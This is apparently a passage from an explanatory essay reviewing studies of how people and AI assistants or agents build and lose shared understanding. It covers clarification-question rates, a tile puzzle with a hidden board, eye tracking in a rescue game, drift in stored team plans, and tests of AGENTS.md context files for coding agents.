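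Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with chat assistants. They report that assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users in the same conversations did so in 6% of theirs. In another dataset, where people played the assistant's part, they also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. The difference was larger in how often users had to reword or correct their requests, which was about 23% of turns with assistants and 7% with people. The tasks in the datasets differed, so the assistants may not account for all of that difference.

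After a user of one of these services had corrected or reworded a request, there was a 30% chance that they would do so again in the next turn, compared with 12% at the start of a conversation. An early misunderstanding may lead to later ones, but a vague or difficult request would also produce several in a row.

The researchers then collected 1,740 opening requests and tested whether models asked a question when one seemed necessary. Models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to about 23% of the requests overall, with 96% appropriate when no question was needed and 2% when one was. A small model reached 54% when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. But the researchers had trained that program in the same way as the ones they used to select the test requests, which probably inflated the result.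 It is also debatable whether some of the requests needed a question, since somebody who asks what causes tailbone pain may be content with a list of causes.

### A puzzle with a hidden board

A count of questions is only indirect evidence of a shared picture, because partners who already understand each other don't need to ask. Poelitz and colleagues based their benchmark on a joint task in which misunderstandings produce visible errors. The Helper sees a pattern of four tiles, and the Worker has to rebuild it from typed messages, using a set of 24 tiles, many of them similar. In half the pairs, the Helper also received an image of the Worker's board each time the Worker reported a move.

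Forty adults in the UK each completed a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. The same tiles recurred in each puzzle, so a pair could settle on short names for them. The researchers recorded exact matches with the pattern, the number of words, and the names each partner used. They also used another language model to label each message as presenting a tile, asking for clarification, correcting a mistake or accepting what the partner had written.

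Pairs with a shared view of the board completed significantly more puzzles correctly (p < 0.001). Neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles. In earlier experiments, pairs of people had made up for a hidden board by talking and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about the same number of words in both conditions, and they made fewer clarification requests and corrections when the board was hidden, although they needed them most then.

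There is a possible reason in the logs. One participant placed a tile and asked whether it was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board, then gave the instruction for the next tile. It could have asked the participant to describe the board. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking questions because they did not get useful answers. Human Workers mostly wrote "done" or "ok", which did not show whether the tile was right. The one-word answer in Austin had a similar weakness.

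The partners' names for the tiles converged, but mostly because people adapted. Participants shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating the colour and pattern in full. As Worker, it also mentioned the tiles' identification numbers, which only it could see, and some people began to use them. The numbers are short and exact, but a person who uses them has to remember or look up which tile each one refers to.

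The shared view fairly clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view. The researchers tested one model and warn that others may behave differently. They also didn't test pairs of people on the same typed task, and some of the human studies they use for comparison involved speech.

A shared view may also make partners feel that they understand each other without improving their work. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people copied a route onto a map. A guide who had the route typed directions to a follower, who drew it. Afterwards, participants recorded what they had been thinking at each action. Pairs in which the guide could see the drawing reported being aligned more often, but their routes were no more accurate (65%, compared with 67% for the other pairs). The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and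 Claude 4.6 Sonnet infer these records from the interaction. Both models inferred the shared goal better than a person's private reasoning, although the goal question had fewer possible answers.

### Watching the advice instead of the scene

An operator has to look away from something to read an assistant's message, even when the message is clear and correct. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, recorded where people looked during a computer game. Thirteen participants from Oklahoma State University moved through a building on a grid, where they had to avoid fire, find keys and reach victims whose health declined with every step. Each person played for up to 15 minutes without an assistant and twice with one. The assistant gave either a single sentence of directions or a longer briefing.

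Before the game, participants took two attention tests, in which they followed moving objects and picked out a target shape. A clustering program divided them into "experts" and "novices" using their test scores, not their rescue experience. The experts were therefore people with strong visual attention, who may differ from professional rescuers in other ways.

With the assistant, participants scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but the total number rescued did not rise significantly. They spent less time looking at the scene and more at the chat window. Based on the published coefficients, the share of viewing time on the scene appears to have fallen by about 18 percentage points among novices and 7 among experts. Experts also moved their eyes around more with the assistant. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a "verification loop", in which experts kept checking the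 advice against the scene.

That interpretation still needs to be tested with wrong advice, which the researchers leave to future work. Experts did not gain significantly more from the assistant than novices did. This offers little reassurance because, in the Mars experiments, participants who had copied an adviser that was always right scored as well as those who had understood the plan.

Looking less at the scene puts the first level of awareness at risk, because an operator reading directions may miss a fire in the next room. But the assistant could also improve her comprehension, because each request displayed the victims' health for five seconds, and participants could not otherwise see it. The researchers did not measure awareness, so the net effect is unknown. The same key press produced both the health display and the advice, so the higher scores may be due more to the display than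 to the language model. Testing the health display alone would separate the two effects. Designers could also try spoken directions, or mark the recommended route on the map, so that operators could follow the advice without looking away from the scene.

### When a plan stays the same and its meaning changes

A misunderstanding about a valve or a tile arises within minutes. But teams now also work for weeks with agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, often using goals and plans stored earlier. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research study from November, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe how such a plan can remain stored after the team has stopped following it.

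One of their examples comes from their own team, which was preparing to meet an engineering group. A file recorded the goal of demonstrating the team's technology and exploring possible collaboration. A team member worked with an agent to turn this into a written plan with an outline and timeline, and another agent generated a presentation from both files. On that day the goal was current and the plan was a sound basis for action. Soon after the meeting, both were likely to be of only historical interest, but an agent searching the store for the team's aims a month later would find the same text in the same place.

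The operator's picture and the machine's can therefore come to differ without either receiving false information. People who attended the meeting know that the plan has served its purpose. The agent has the file and perhaps a transcript of the discussion, somewhere among the 186 the team had stored by the time of writing. Lindley and colleagues argue that a plan's status also depends on who is using it and why. Someone writing a history of the project can rely on the old goal file, but it would be the wrong guide for preparing next week's meeting.

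They describe the work as a cycle in which a team builds enough common understanding to act, and its actions then change the circumstances. People's interpretations drift, sometimes harmlessly, and the team has to rebuild its understanding before the next step that depends on it. A machine-learning team they studied went through this cycle with quarterly objectives, two-week work periods and regular reviews. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective while they differed over priorities or what would count as success. Agents increased the volume of code and analysis, so more work accumulated before anyone noticed these differences. Updates to an agent's model, tools or stored memory, which Lou and colleagues also warn about, can leave a team following the same plan with what is in practice a different partner.

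The evidence for the cycle is qualitative and comes from four members of a scientific team, seven members of the machine-learning team, and the researchers' own workplace. The researchers used interviews, observed sessions and their own reflections, and had AI systems help with the analysis. They did not measure how often drift occurred or how much harm it did. As they acknowledge, the framework is untested, and the cases that inspired it cannot also confirm it. It is also loose enough to fit almost any long project. A firmer version would make a prediction, for example that agents' work needs more correction the longer the team goes without meeting.

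### Questions, assumptions and checkpoints

The scientific team had its agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Members often answered together, and once three colleagues gave three different answers to the same question. Any of them could have briefed the agent alone and received an analysis that fit only their own interpretation. The question helped because it made the colleagues talk to each other. But the agent's records left out much of the discussion that led to their agreement, so the agent could have the team's answer without the reasons for it.

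Whether an assistant should ask a clarifying question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Suppose the question takes time *q*, a misunderstanding wastes time *C*, and the assistant estimates a probability *p* that it has misunderstood. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when *pC* is greater than *q*. If the question takes half a minute and closing the wrong valve would cause a four-hour disruption, it should ask when *p* is above about 0.2%. If the misunderstanding is about a wording choice that takes a minute to fix, it should ask only when *p* is above 50%. An instruction to ask more questions does not account for this difference.

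The rule works only if the assistant allows that it might be wrong. If its map lists one valve on Mill Street, it will put *p* at zero and never ask. Stating the assumption would still help. The reply "closing the valve at the eastern end will cut off twelve houses" takes no extra turn. If the operator read it and knew enough, she would object that it refers to the wrong end of the street. But an assumption is easy to miss in a long reply or among twenty harmless ones, and in the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, assistants gave more than users had asked for in 45% of their turns.

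For longer work, Lindley and colleagues recommend checkpoints at what they call consequential moments. These are moments when somebody is about to act on a plan or record whose status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Handovers are a common case. In the scientific team, colleagues passed on code and analyses that showed what an agent had done but often not why, so the next person had to reconstruct the reasons.

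A well-placed checkpoint could catch outdated plans that regular meetings would catch too late. If, for illustration, a plan has a 2% chance each working day of going out of date unnoticed, the chance that it is out of date is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, after ten days, and 33% after twenty. A team that reviews its plans every two weeks therefore faces the 18% risk just before each review. Checking the plan immediately before an agent sends a report to a client removes most of that risk for the report, and still lets the agent draft and redraft freely beforehand.

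It is hard to know when to check a plan, because the system may not be able to detect that the plan is out of date. It is more practical to trigger checks by features of the action, such as whether anyone can reverse it or whether it passes responsibility to somebody else. The check must also include a question that could reveal a problem. "Has anything changed since we agreed this goal on 3 May?" is better than an "approve" button, which a busy person can press without thinking about the plan.

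### Shared files

Teams often try to give agents a lasting shared picture by writing it down. Many software projects now include a context file that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to work on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files with four coding agents on 438 programming tasks, 138 of them from projects whose developers had added their own file. The files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average but did not generally improve the share of tasks completed.

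Agents did better with files written by developers than with files generated by language models (p = 0.038), but not significantly better than with no file (p = 0.21). The agents followed the files' instructions well, which led them to explore and test more and so raised the cost. General project overviews did not help. The researchers advise developers to include only requirements that the agent would not find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention.

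In a smaller test, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on success. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, attempted up to 17 tasks each. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with the full file, while Codex succeeded in 59% without it and 57% with it. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri's analysis of near misses is more informative. The agents failed because they made programming errors or chose a poor design, and nothing in the context file would have prevented this.

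One project's context file did seem to save time. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about a quarter faster. This exploratory result comes from five tasks, but it fits the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues, because the warning was a specific fact that changed what the agent should do. Khatri also cites an earlier study that found shorter running times with context files.

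These experiments provide less evidence about drift than about well-defined tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 138 task descriptions to make them precise, which removed much of the ambiguity that a shared file might have resolved. Both teams scored the agents by whether their code passed tests, so a solution that passed but ignored what the developers currently wanted would have counted as a success. Neither team tested outdated files. Since agents follow written instructions well, an obsolete instruction could do more harm than an unhelpful overview.

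A file meant to give a team and its agents a shared picture should therefore record each goal along with when it applies, who can change it and what would make it obsolete. In the Microsoft example, listing the meeting date as the goal's end date would have been enough to warn a later agent. An end date will not cover unexpected changes, such as the engineering group asking for a different kind of meeting. Someone who learns of such a change has to remember that the file exists and correct it.
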